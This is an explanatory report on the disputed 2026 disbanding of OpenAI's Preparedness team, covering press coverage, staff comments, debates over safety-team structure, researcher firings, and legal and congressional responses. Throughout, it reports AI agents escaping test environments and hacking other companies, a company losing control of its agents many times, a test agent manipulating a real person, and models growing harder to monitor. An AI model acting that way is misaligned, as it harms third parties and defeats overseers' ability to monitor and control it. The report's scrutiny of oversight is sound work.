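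iXBT treated the news almost entirely as a change in organisation. It described a move from a separate team to distributed responsibility, and concluded that OpenAI no longer had a unit with the old structure of accountability. This was sober and easy to follow. But without the Hugging Face attack, its readers had no way of knowing why anyone outside the company would care who ran the tests.

HWSW left out the Financial Times's report that existing teams had taken over the Preparedness team's duties. This is the most misleading omission in the table, because HWSW's readers could reasonably have thought that OpenAI had stopped assessing catastrophic risks altogether.

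### The corrections by Engadget and The Next Web

Engadget's original article stood for almost 24 hours. On 18 August, it changed the headline to report OpenAI's denial, added the company's statement and apologised for publishing inaccurate information. It left the old text underneath.

Engadget conceded more in its apology than the public evidence required. Dent's headline had included the word "reportedly", and the Financial Times had indeed reported the closure. Engadget evidently believed the denial, and so accepted one side's account of a dispute.

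The Next Web instead put the denial at the top of its article, noted that the Financial Times had not retracted its report, and left the original text unchanged. It also admitted that it had not asked OpenAI for comment before publication "and should have done".

This was closer to the evidence, but the update was incomplete. The headline still stated that OpenAI had split up the team. The summary opened with the denial but ended by repeating that the company "calls it streamlining before an IPO". The corrected page therefore reported OpenAI's denial that it had closed the team and, three sentences later, its explanation for closing it.

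Many outlets probably failed to ask OpenAI for comment. CTech, HWSW, PCWPlus, iXBT, Gagadget and IT Home do not mention contacting the company. If one of them had done so on Monday morning, OpenAI might have issued its denial before most of the articles appeared. OpenAI could also have responded sooner, since the Financial Times report had been public since the weekend.

### What readers of the uncorrected versions would believe

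Canaltech's article still did not mention the denial on 18 August, at most a day after it was issued. It is unclear whether the other outlets ever added it. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, still presented the team's closure as fact on 9 September.

Some copies are also hard to correct. Several automated news feeds reproduced the opening of O'Brien's article, including one in Arabic with a space reserved for an AI-written explanation of why the news mattered. A later change at The Verge would not necessarily reach those feeds, and Gagadget would have to correct seven pages.

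A person who read only one of the early versions could still believe that:

- **The closure is an established fact.** The Verge, Engadget, PCWPlus and IT Home signalled in their headlines that it was unconfirmed. The other outlets did not.
- **OpenAI confirmed it.** Fischer attributed the "streamlining" explanation to the company, and CTech presented Brockman's comment as a defence of the closure. Both made it look as if OpenAI had admitted closing the team and was only arguing about the reasons.
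- **Nobody in particular is in charge.** The early articles could not include the name of Saachi Jain, to whom OpenAI says its research leaders for the three main risks report.
- **The team could have stopped a dangerous model.** This was the impression that The Next Web gave, and it remained in the article after the update.

The second belief is the most damaging to OpenAI, because anyone who holds it would take the later denial for a change of story.

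The same reader would be right that Scandinaro no longer headed the team and that different people were now responsible for different risks.

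## What safety researchers and former OpenAI staff said

Some of the remarks that readers took as reactions to the reported closure in August 2026 were made before the report. Jan Leike made his in May 2024, and a joke about a curse on OpenAI's safety jobs dated from July. Current staff complained to journalists in August, but mostly about constant reorganisations and pressure to release products quickly.

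The fullest statement by former staff came in October, when Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, published an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They defended their conduct and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, but did not mention the Preparedness team.

### What current staff said

Before OpenAI's denial, unnamed people described the mood in the company to the Financial Times, citing constant reorganisations and anxiety over safety. Neither of their two remarks on safety was specifically about the Preparedness team.

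A few days earlier, WIRED had published a more specific complaint from current and former employees, who said that the pressure to ship new models and products quickly "made it difficult for staffers to sufficiently prioritize safety, security, and alignment". Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, summarised the complaint in its 14 August issue, *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*.

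If those employees are right, the main problem was the schedule. A separate Preparedness team would have faced the same deadlines as specialists inside other teams, though it might have been better placed to object.

At least a day before the Financial Times published its report, WIRED had also reported that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness but was staying at OpenAI. The earlier report makes the Financial Times's account of his move more credible, but it does not help establish whether the team had also ended, which is disputed.

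Transformer mentioned Scandinaro's move in half a sentence and did not report a closure. The newsletter skipped the following Friday's issue, which would have come out in the days after the report and the denial.

#### Staff who spoke under their own names

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, publicly praised the restrictions on Astra. He wrote that some of them slowed internal development, but that they were the right decisions and he was proud of OpenAI for making them. Employees have more reason to hide their names when they criticise their company than when they praise it, so the named comments will look more positive than the unnamed ones whatever most of the staff think.

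According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which popularised "pacing", Wang's term for controlling the speed of AI development. The petition shows that concern about speed went well beyond a few unhappy sources, but its title refers to the pace of the work, not to who assessed the risks.

In early August, a few weeks after he resigned, Joshua Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, also wrote about San Francisco's AGI social scene. He said that nearly everyone in it was very young, and that people there combined absolute belief in the importance of AGI with a kind of disbelief that anything mattered. Transformer quoted him before the Financial Times report appeared.

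### Old remarks presented as new

#### Jan Leike and the "shiny products"

In his article for The Verge, O'Brien presented Leike's 2024 complaint about "shiny products" as a new comment to the Financial Times. Fortune had reprinted the phrase in an October 2024 article on the end of the AGI Readiness team, and it was by then the best-known criticism of OpenAI by a former employee. O'Brien quoted only those two words, but a journalist with a new interview would normally have quoted more.

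The retelling also made the criticism harsher. Leike had written that safety had "taken a backseat", but in O'Brien's version OpenAI was "ignoring" it. The Next Web kept O'Brien's wording and added that Leike had "put it bluntly" to the Financial Times.

In other posts that week, Leike wrote that OpenAI was carrying "an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity" and was long overdue in taking the implications of AGI seriously, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI still had a separate Preparedness team then, so he cannot have been complaining about its loss.

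Leike's remark supports the view that OpenAI's priorities had worried insiders for years. It is not evidence that he commented on the company's safety work in 2026, though he may have.

#### The Harry Potter curse

In an Engadget article about the Preparedness team on 17 August, Dent cited an unnamed analyst who likened OpenAI's safety jobs to a Harry Potter curse that stops any teacher of Defence Against the Dark Arts from keeping the job for more than a year. The comparison apparently came from a commentator named Curran, who made it in July about Heidecke's exit.

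Gizmodo joked about the same exit, comparing OpenAI's safety leaders to the drummers of Spinal Tap, a fictional rock band that keeps losing them. It listed Leike, Miles Brundage and Andrea Vallone among those who had left. Vallone had led safety research related to mental health and left about a year after Brundage.

The curse fits the Preparedness team better than it fits Heidecke, who had run safety systems for about two years. None of the team's three heads kept the job for a full year:

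| Head of Preparedness | Approximate time in the job | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | 9 months, from October 2023 | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | 8 months, from July 2024 | Intern on OpenAI's health care team |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Less than 6 months, from February 2026 | Recursive self-improvement at OpenAI |

A head who stays less than a year can take only a few models from first tests to release, and each successor has to earn the research leaders' trust again. But all three heads in the table moved to other work inside OpenAI rather than resigning in protest.

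#### Before or after the denial?

Most of the comments that bear on the August report came before OpenAI's denial of 18 August, and several came before the report itself.

| Who | When | Before or after the denial | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | May 2024 | Before | OpenAI's priorities |
| Curran | July 2026 | Before | Heidecke's exit |
| Staff quoted by WIRED | By 14 August 2026 | Before | Pressure to release products |
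| Ball | By 14 August 2026 | Before | Restrictions on Astra |
| Staff quoted by the Financial Times | About 15 August 2026 | Before | Reorganisations and lack of focus |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | October 2026 | After | Their dismissal and OpenAI's safety culture |

### How much do departures prove?

Many of the August articles used departures as evidence that OpenAI no longer cared about safety. Lawfare had set out the reasoning in 2024, after Leike and Ilya Sutskever left. By that reasoning, both believed that controlling very advanced AI was the most important problem, and OpenAI was perhaps the best place to work on it, so they would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work.

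Lawfare considered several other explanations. The two men might not have believed in the danger, OpenAI might already have solved the problem, or people inside the company might have realised that it would never build anything dangerous enough. In the last two cases, OpenAI would have been shrinking a division it no longer needed while the division's leaders tried to stay relevant. Lawfare found this implausible, partly because both men were so talented.

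The argument depends on OpenAI being the best place to do the work. A researcher who thinks another company, a university or a government institute has become better may leave even if OpenAI's commitment has not changed. Brundage left partly because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. Achiam planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs.

If resigning is a sign of lost confidence, Scandinaro's decision to stay should count in OpenAI's favour, but only slightly, because he had joined six months earlier and may have been more interested in his new subject than in running a team.

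### The argument over embedded safety work

The August report revived an older disagreement about whether safety work is better done within other teams or by a separate team with its own manager, like the Preparedness team in 2023.

#### Who sees the whole picture?

The Next Web objected mainly that "no single team now holds the whole picture". This matters because a model can be more dangerous than its result in any one subject suggests. For example, a model might score just below the High threshold for biology and also be able to run long projects without supervision. The biology specialists may not know about the second ability, and the people who measured it may not see why it matters for biology.

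The Hugging Face attack shows how harmful such gaps can be, because what some staff knew about the agents' message board did not reach the leaders who needed it. But OpenAI still had a Preparedness team then, according to the Financial Times' dates. Having a separate team was therefore not enough to get the warning to the right people, although it is unclear whether the team had any part in that test.

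A former employee said OpenAI's safety work was hard to follow under earlier arrangements too. In April 2025, the employee told Obsolete, Garrison Lovely's newsletter, that details of the company's safety procedures had been "very siloed". The employee said they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. OpenAI had only just announced that preparedness work was spread across several teams, so the complaint was probably at least partly about the years when it had a separate preparedness team.

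Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in the memo that WIRED saw that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He gave this as a reason for the July 2026 reorganisation and for having the safety teams report to the same executive as alignment research. Bringing safety staff closer to researchers can solve that problem but worsen another, because specialists in different risks may then see less of each other.

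Someone above the specialists can still combine their results. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group, was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including all decisions about which safeguards were necessary. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, the same month the Preparedness team reportedly closed. If she still had those duties, the company lost the person with an overview of every risk just as it was dividing the work by subject.

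#### Who can defend an unwelcome finding?

AInauten, a news site that summarised O'Brien's article, commented that a standalone team can defend uncomfortable findings against product pressure, and that this check would be missing when several teams share the responsibility.

The pressure can be subtle. A biologist on a model team might want two more weeks to investigate a worrying result when her manager, who writes her performance review, has promised the model by Friday. She might describe the result as uncertain, which is true, and agree to look at it again after the release. If she worked on a separate team, her manager's job would be to find such results, so the disagreement would be between two managers and could go up to the leadership.

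Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2024, when the company had a separate Preparedness team. Fortune reported that October that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and more commercially minded staff.

Fortune's sources said that safety staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A separate team's independence matters less if the leadership can set a deadline too short for thorough testing.

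Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on "AGI safety and preparedness" were already being "increasingly marginalized". His worries had begun before the board removed Altman in November 2023. Altman's return, and the removal of three board members who focused on AGI safety, "sort of sealed the deal" for him. He acknowledged that he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes.

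On this view, the Preparedness team's strength depended on whether the people above it wanted to hear bad news, and moving or keeping the team would not change that.

#### Who learns sooner?

The argument for embedding safety specialists with developers is that a separate team can receive a model late, after its developers have made most of the important choices. The team can then do little except recommend more safeguards or a delay. Embedded specialists can see a dangerous ability appear during training and suggest changing the training data, the rewards or the test environment. Greg Brockman and Chen both argued in 2026 that safety work should be part of model development.

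Some people outside OpenAI had made a similar case two years earlier. After OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, Aaron Holmes wrote in The Information that the reorganisation might be a good idea. Several AI safety experts had told him that separating the team from other researchers may have been a problem all along, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

Holmes thought the critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority, because it seemed to put more power directly under Altman. The new Safety and Security Committee had the same weakness at first, because its only members were Altman and three other directors, who together made up half of the company's board.

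Superalignment also did a different kind of work from Preparedness. It did research, and researchers benefit from sharing ideas and computing power with colleagues. The Preparedness team judged other people's models, and some independence from those people helps. The experts' argument is therefore weaker when applied to Preparedness.

The Next Web added that plenty of security organisations had moved their specialists into engineering teams and called it an improvement, but it named none. Organisations usually describe their own changes as improvements, so this is not strong evidence.

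#### What the summer of 2026 adds

The restrictions on Astra are the best example for supporters of embedding, because OpenAI announced them about a week after the Preparedness team reportedly closed. But a week is too short to credit the new arrangement, since the evaluations and thresholds predated it and most of the people were probably the same. Public pressure over the Hugging Face attack also gave OpenAI's leadership strong reason to listen in August. A separate team is most useful when assessors report something the leadership does not want to hear, and the Astra decision does not show how the leadership would respond in that case.

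Another event that summer suggests that independence has its own limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no products to sell, acknowledged that the controls in its model evaluations had not been precise enough, and an agent in one of its tests had tried to manipulate a real person. The institute said it had prioritized building harder evaluations because models were improving so quickly.

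In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim mentioned this case alongside OpenAI's failure to monitor its agents. He argued that the pace of AI development and the pressure to keep up had pushed safety and security aside. That explanation applies to both organisations, whereas commercial pressure explains only OpenAI's case.

The evidence does not clearly favour either arrangement. OpenAI had serious problems while it had a separate team, so bringing back the old structure would not be enough. But embedding mostly improves speed and technical knowledge, and neither protects an assessor from a manager who wants to release a model. A company could combine the two by placing specialists in the model teams while a separate group decides what to test, controls the specialists' pay and writes the final assessment.

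#### Independence from outside the company

Other researchers want outside auditors to do part of the job. Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until October 2024, launched the auditing organisation AVERI in January 2026. It published its founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, with 47 co-authors, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The framework defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of AI companies.

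Seven months before the Financial Times report, Brundage had chosen outside auditing as a response to weak internal oversight. An outside auditor does not depend on the company for salary or promotion, but may depend on it for access and future work.

Outside evaluators can also keep their tests secret from the company. MINT Research quotes three Google DeepMind researchers, William Isaac, Sol Messing and Kristian Lum, who described a test arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expected this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. An internal team can hide its questions from the model's developers, but both work for the same company.

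In September, Altman promised to involve outside evaluators more closely at OpenAI. Within weeks, the company fired the researcher who had been the technical contact for one of those evaluators.

### The October firings

OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the beginning of October 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that by 9 October they had published their letter and OpenAI had responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

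All three had worked on AI safety for years:

- **Tomek Korbak** had worked at Anthropic earlier in his career. At OpenAI he co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy and was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.
- **Jasmine Wang** had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.
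- **Mikita Balesni** was a founding member of Apollo Research, a group that studies misaligned AI. He worked on alignment evaluations and also took part in the Hugging Face investigation.

They shared an interest in monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. People or other AI systems can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The method fails if the model stops writing its reasoning in a form they can understand.

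#### What each side said about the reasons

Three fired OpenAI employees told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI repeatedly denied this and said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

The letter is more cautious than the allegation in NPR's report. In it the three do not directly accuse OpenAI of retaliation. They write that they followed the norms of the time, and that the sudden dismissals left their colleagues guessing where the line was. They also respond in detail to the stories that were circulating about them:

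| Subject | Their answer |
|---|---|
| A leak to The Information about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor | None of them was the source, and the article damaged their own work |
| Korbak's contact with outside investigators | He tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation |
| Balesni's contact with other companies | He was working on joint commitments, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
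| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had it for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes |
| A shared memo for the board | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they believe that the assumption behind it is mistaken |
| News of the firings | They did not give it to the media |

The letter confirms that Wang opened an email she was not supposed to read, that Korbak and Balesni communicated extensively with people outside the company, and that Balesni also shared material with them. The disagreement is mainly about whether the three had permission and whether they took enough care.

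Korbak's case is the hardest to judge from outside. He and his colleagues write that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its rules "in real time". If so, he could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule that OpenAI wrote later or explained badly. OpenAI could also have had evidence of a clear breach but not wanted to publish it because that would reveal the information it was trying to protect.

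The accounts of what Wang and Balesni did should be easier to check. Wang's request to the IT department and her report to the executive would have left written records. Balesni says he coordinated his work with board members and senior executives, who could confirm or deny it.

#### Did the three connect their firing to the August report?

Korbak and colleagues did not mention the reported closure in their letter, and none of them said they had worked on the Preparedness team. Their dismissal is therefore not evidence that OpenAI had disbanded the team.

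They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, because these had "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The Preparedness team's absence from that list shows little, since under OpenAI's rules the team assessed models and did not supervise how the company treated its employees.

The firings affect the argument over embedded safety work. Critics of embedding fear that a manager with a product to release will pressure an assessor. A separate team can reduce that risk, but OpenAI can dismiss its members too. If safety staff believe that contact with outside experts could get them fired, they will be more careful about it whichever team they are on.

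Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, employees who do not know those reasons may decide it is safer to say less. The three asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A written rule would also help OpenAI, which could cite it in any future case.

#### The promise to outside auditors

The researchers' other recommendations were about models and auditors. They wanted OpenAI and its competitors to stop making changes that would make models harder to monitor, for as long as safety depends on monitoring. They wrote that the most advanced models were already getting harder to monitor. Korbak had been investigating why this had happened in Astra-class models.

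They also wanted OpenAI to keep the promise Altman made publicly on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access.

OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment. The fear was still reasonable, because Korbak had been METR's technical contact and two of the three had worked on the investigation. METR and Redwood Research spent only six days at OpenAI for that investigation, so the promised employee-like access would be a large change. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps this promise more easily than how it organises its safety teams, because the auditors can report whether they got in.

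## What lawmakers, regulators and courts did, August to December 2026

No member of the US Congress or California official appears to have commented publicly on the reported closure of the Preparedness team. European and British authorities responded to AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems, but reports do not connect those responses to the team. Officials acted against OpenAI in this period because of the Hugging Face attack, later incidents and the firing of three safety researchers.

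The Next Web's August article on the reported closure mentioned that House Democrats had written to OpenAI and that a British regulator was monitoring the problem. Both were responding to what the agents had done, not to the reported closure.

The lack of comment is weak evidence about whether OpenAI closed the team. The company denied the report within about three days, and lawmakers could already ask about a break-in that OpenAI had admitted, which was a much stronger basis for an inquiry than a disputed change to an organisation chart.

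### The OECD database entry

A database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry that gives the closure as fact. The entry is dated 16 August, two days before OpenAI's denial. It is not an official reaction, though it looks like one. An AI system wrote the summary, and the page carries a disclaimer against reporting its contents as the official views of the OECD or its members.

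The database classes the closure as a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The AI-generated explanation mentions possible harm to health, security and communities, but the labels on the same page list only reputational and economic or property harm, with business as the only affected group. This mismatch suggests that nobody checked the entry closely. The entry does not independently confirm the closure, because the AI system was summarising press reports.

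### What the law requires when a company reorganises its safety staff

California and the European Union both expect an AI company to write down how it manages catastrophic risks and then to follow that account. Neither requires a separate team for those risks, but a reorganisation can break the rules if it makes the written account untrue or leaves nobody to do a required task.

#### California's SB 53

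Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law applies in full to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2026). Developers must also publish a report when they release or substantially modify a model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and share their assessments of catastrophic risk (Fortune, 2025).

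Three of the law's rules matter most for a reorganisation:

- **Internal governance.** The framework must describe how the company makes sure that it carries out its own procedures. The company must then follow the framework.
- **Material changes.** If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- **Misleading statements.** The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework. The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

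The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The 30-day rule covers changes to the framework, so a company can move its staff without telling anyone if the published text is still accurate. Suppose a company's framework says that a separate team of testers must approve every model. The company would break SB 53 if it moved the testers into its product teams, left the old text online and released a model without the team's approval. If it first published a new framework and explained the change, it would probably comply, even if the new arrangement gave the testers less independence.

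OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, three days after denying that it had closed the team, it said on LinkedIn that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

#### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks" (large-scale risks to the public or the economy). They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act lets the companies decide how to organise this work.

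The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, goes into more detail. It is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI signed. Signatories promise to assign four kinds of responsibility:

| Responsibility | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents |
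| Support and monitoring | Helping with this work and checking on it, including through risk assessments |
| Assurance | Telling the board or a similar body whether the process is good enough |

They must also give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible, and keep the description of who is responsible up to date.

The code does not require these people to sit in one team. In its model arrangement, the executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks and delegate some of that responsibility to their managers. This is close to embedded safety work, but an executive with no responsibility for research or products must oversee support and monitoring.

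#### Would moving the work break either set of rules?

Moving the preparedness work to other teams would probably not have been a breach in itself, though that depends partly on whose account is right.

| Duty | If the Financial Times is right | If OpenAI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the published framework (SB 53) | Probably no breach, because OpenAI's current documents assign no work to a Preparedness team | No change that would cause a breach |
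| Publish material changes (SB 53) | Nothing to publish unless the framework itself changed | Nothing to publish |
| Assign responsibility (EU code) | No breach if the subject leaders and their managers have clear duties | Three research leaders report to Saachi Jain, but the rest of the arrangement is unknown |
| Provide enough resources (EU code) | Possible breach if the specialists lost staff or computing power | No reported change |
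| Make no misleading statements (SB 53) | The denial could be a problem | The denial was accurate |

OpenAI benefits because its current documents say little about the team. If the 2023 framework had still been in force, OpenAI could hardly have closed the team without first rewriting that document.

In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI answered that its own framework was ambiguously worded (Nolan, 2026). Because SB 53 holds companies to their own promises, it also gives them a reason to avoid making precise ones.

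OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the head of Preparedness a role in proposing changes to it, and that post may now be empty. Other officials can still propose changes, so an empty post is unlikely to count as a material change. But if OpenAI abolished the post, it would need to correct the document.

If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI's denial may have created a bigger legal risk for the company than closing the team did. The attorney general could ask whether OpenAI misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that the team still existed in some form and that the company issued the denial in good faith. That would be a strong defence, because "disbanded" can mean several things. There is no sign that the attorney general has raised the question.

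The reorganisation of research and safety in early July is harder to justify under the EU code than the reported closure. It put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title covers both research and safety. If she is also the executive in charge of monitoring systemic risks, OpenAI does not follow the code's model arrangement, though it may have given that role to somebody else. Not following the model would not prove a breach, because a company can meet the commitment in another way.

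### What Congress asked

#### The letters to OpenAI

On 10 August, about five days before the Financial Times published its report, House Democrats first wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, which came from Representative Casar's office, they asked for the agents' logs and called for oversight hearings, a full investigation and federal rules.

OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the reply insufficient and listed the questions it had left open. These included what level OpenAI had assigned the models under the Preparedness Framework, who had made that decision and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began (Casar 2026).

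This question is the closest any of the letters came to asking about the Preparedness team. A full answer would show who assessed the models used in the attack, and might show whether the team helped assess them. Casar had already asked it on 10 August, so it was not a response to the reported closure. He also asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing recursive self-improvement, Dylan Scandinaro's new subject, before it could guarantee that such an attack would not happen again.

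On 9 September, more than three weeks after the Financial Times report, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote about OpenAI without mentioning the team. Researchers had by then found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal (2026) asked how the company had failed to notice the posts, why it had limited the outside investigation of the attack, and why it had released Astra knowing that the model was harder to monitor.

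Blumenthal's only questions about OpenAI's internal oversight were about the Safety and Security Committee. He asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, and whether OpenAI had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. These questions are useful whether or not the Preparedness team still exists.

On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation through a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. His letter mentioned AI experts' warnings about existential risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models.

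OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied that the company had investigated the attack extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The article also connected the senators' concern to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

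#### The letter about the fired researchers

Twenty House Democrats wrote again on 29 October, this time mainly about the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

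The letter adds to what the three researchers had said about their dismissal. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company.

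SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report certain dangers to the authorities or to managers, but not when they talk to outside research groups. This may be why the lawmakers asked Altman for a promise.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

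If the report is accurate, the warning reached people with the power to act on it, and they decided that the schedule mattered more.

#### The bills

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office. It became part of the August debate over OpenAI's pause on Astra.

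The Department of Homeland Security could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model does something risky that its developer did not intend. Officials could order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy, according to another article on Representative Lieu's website.

Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill by the end of 2026 because the most advanced models were already hacking other companies. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

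A shutdown power helps only if someone recognises the danger in time. OpenAI's own staff let the cyber tests continue after the June alert, and Homeland Security would probably have known even less at that point. Companies would still need people who can interpret the warning signs, although the bill, as described, would not require them to work in a separate team.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a much broader bill, with Casar as sponsor of the House version. It would ban the development of "superintelligent AI" and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

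### California's lawsuit

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*).

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group. In the press release *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

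California Attorney General Bonta filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court. Its title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state can therefore argue that OpenAI's tests were dangerous and its public assurances misleading without first proving that the company broke its published framework.

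The state makes four main allegations in the opening pages:

- The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.
- OpenAI told the public that it kept strict control over its tests, but did not follow its own internal policies.
- OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
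- OpenAI obstructed the investigation, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

#### Does the state mention the team?

The state blames an "internal culture" that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. The opening paragraphs of the complaint, which summarise the state's case, do not mention the Preparedness team, its reported closure or the number of people working on safety.

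One reason is that the attack came before the reported closure, so the closure cannot have caused it. The closure could matter more to the state's request for an injunction, which concerns OpenAI's future conduct, or to incidents after July.

The lawsuit could still reveal more about the team. To prove that OpenAI ignored its own policies, the state may need to show who was responsible for the tests and what they reported to the leadership. The court could order OpenAI to produce internal records, such as organisation charts and budgets, which would help settle whether the team kept its staff and resources.

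The size of a company's safety team may also reveal less than it once did about how well the company monitors its models. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) noted METR's testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions to keep the models under control. A company could keep every safety employee and still monitor its models poorly if those systems were switched off or missed the danger.

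The complaint contains allegations, which OpenAI can contest in court.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because both companies had disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg did not connect the plans to the Preparedness team.

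Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect a few days after the date the Financial Times gave for the team's closure, but OpenAI's duties under the AI Act had already applied for a year.

OpenAI may be able to argue that the Act does not cover the Hugging Face attack. The law exempts some research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market, and OpenAI says it never planned to release the research prototype that did most of the damage. This defence is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was already on sale.

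It would also be a poor answer to questions about who manages risk at OpenAI, because the company provides other models in the EU that the Act does cover. An investigation could therefore include how duties are divided among Glaese, Jain and the research leaders. The Commission can demand documents that show who is responsible for systemic risks and what resources they have.
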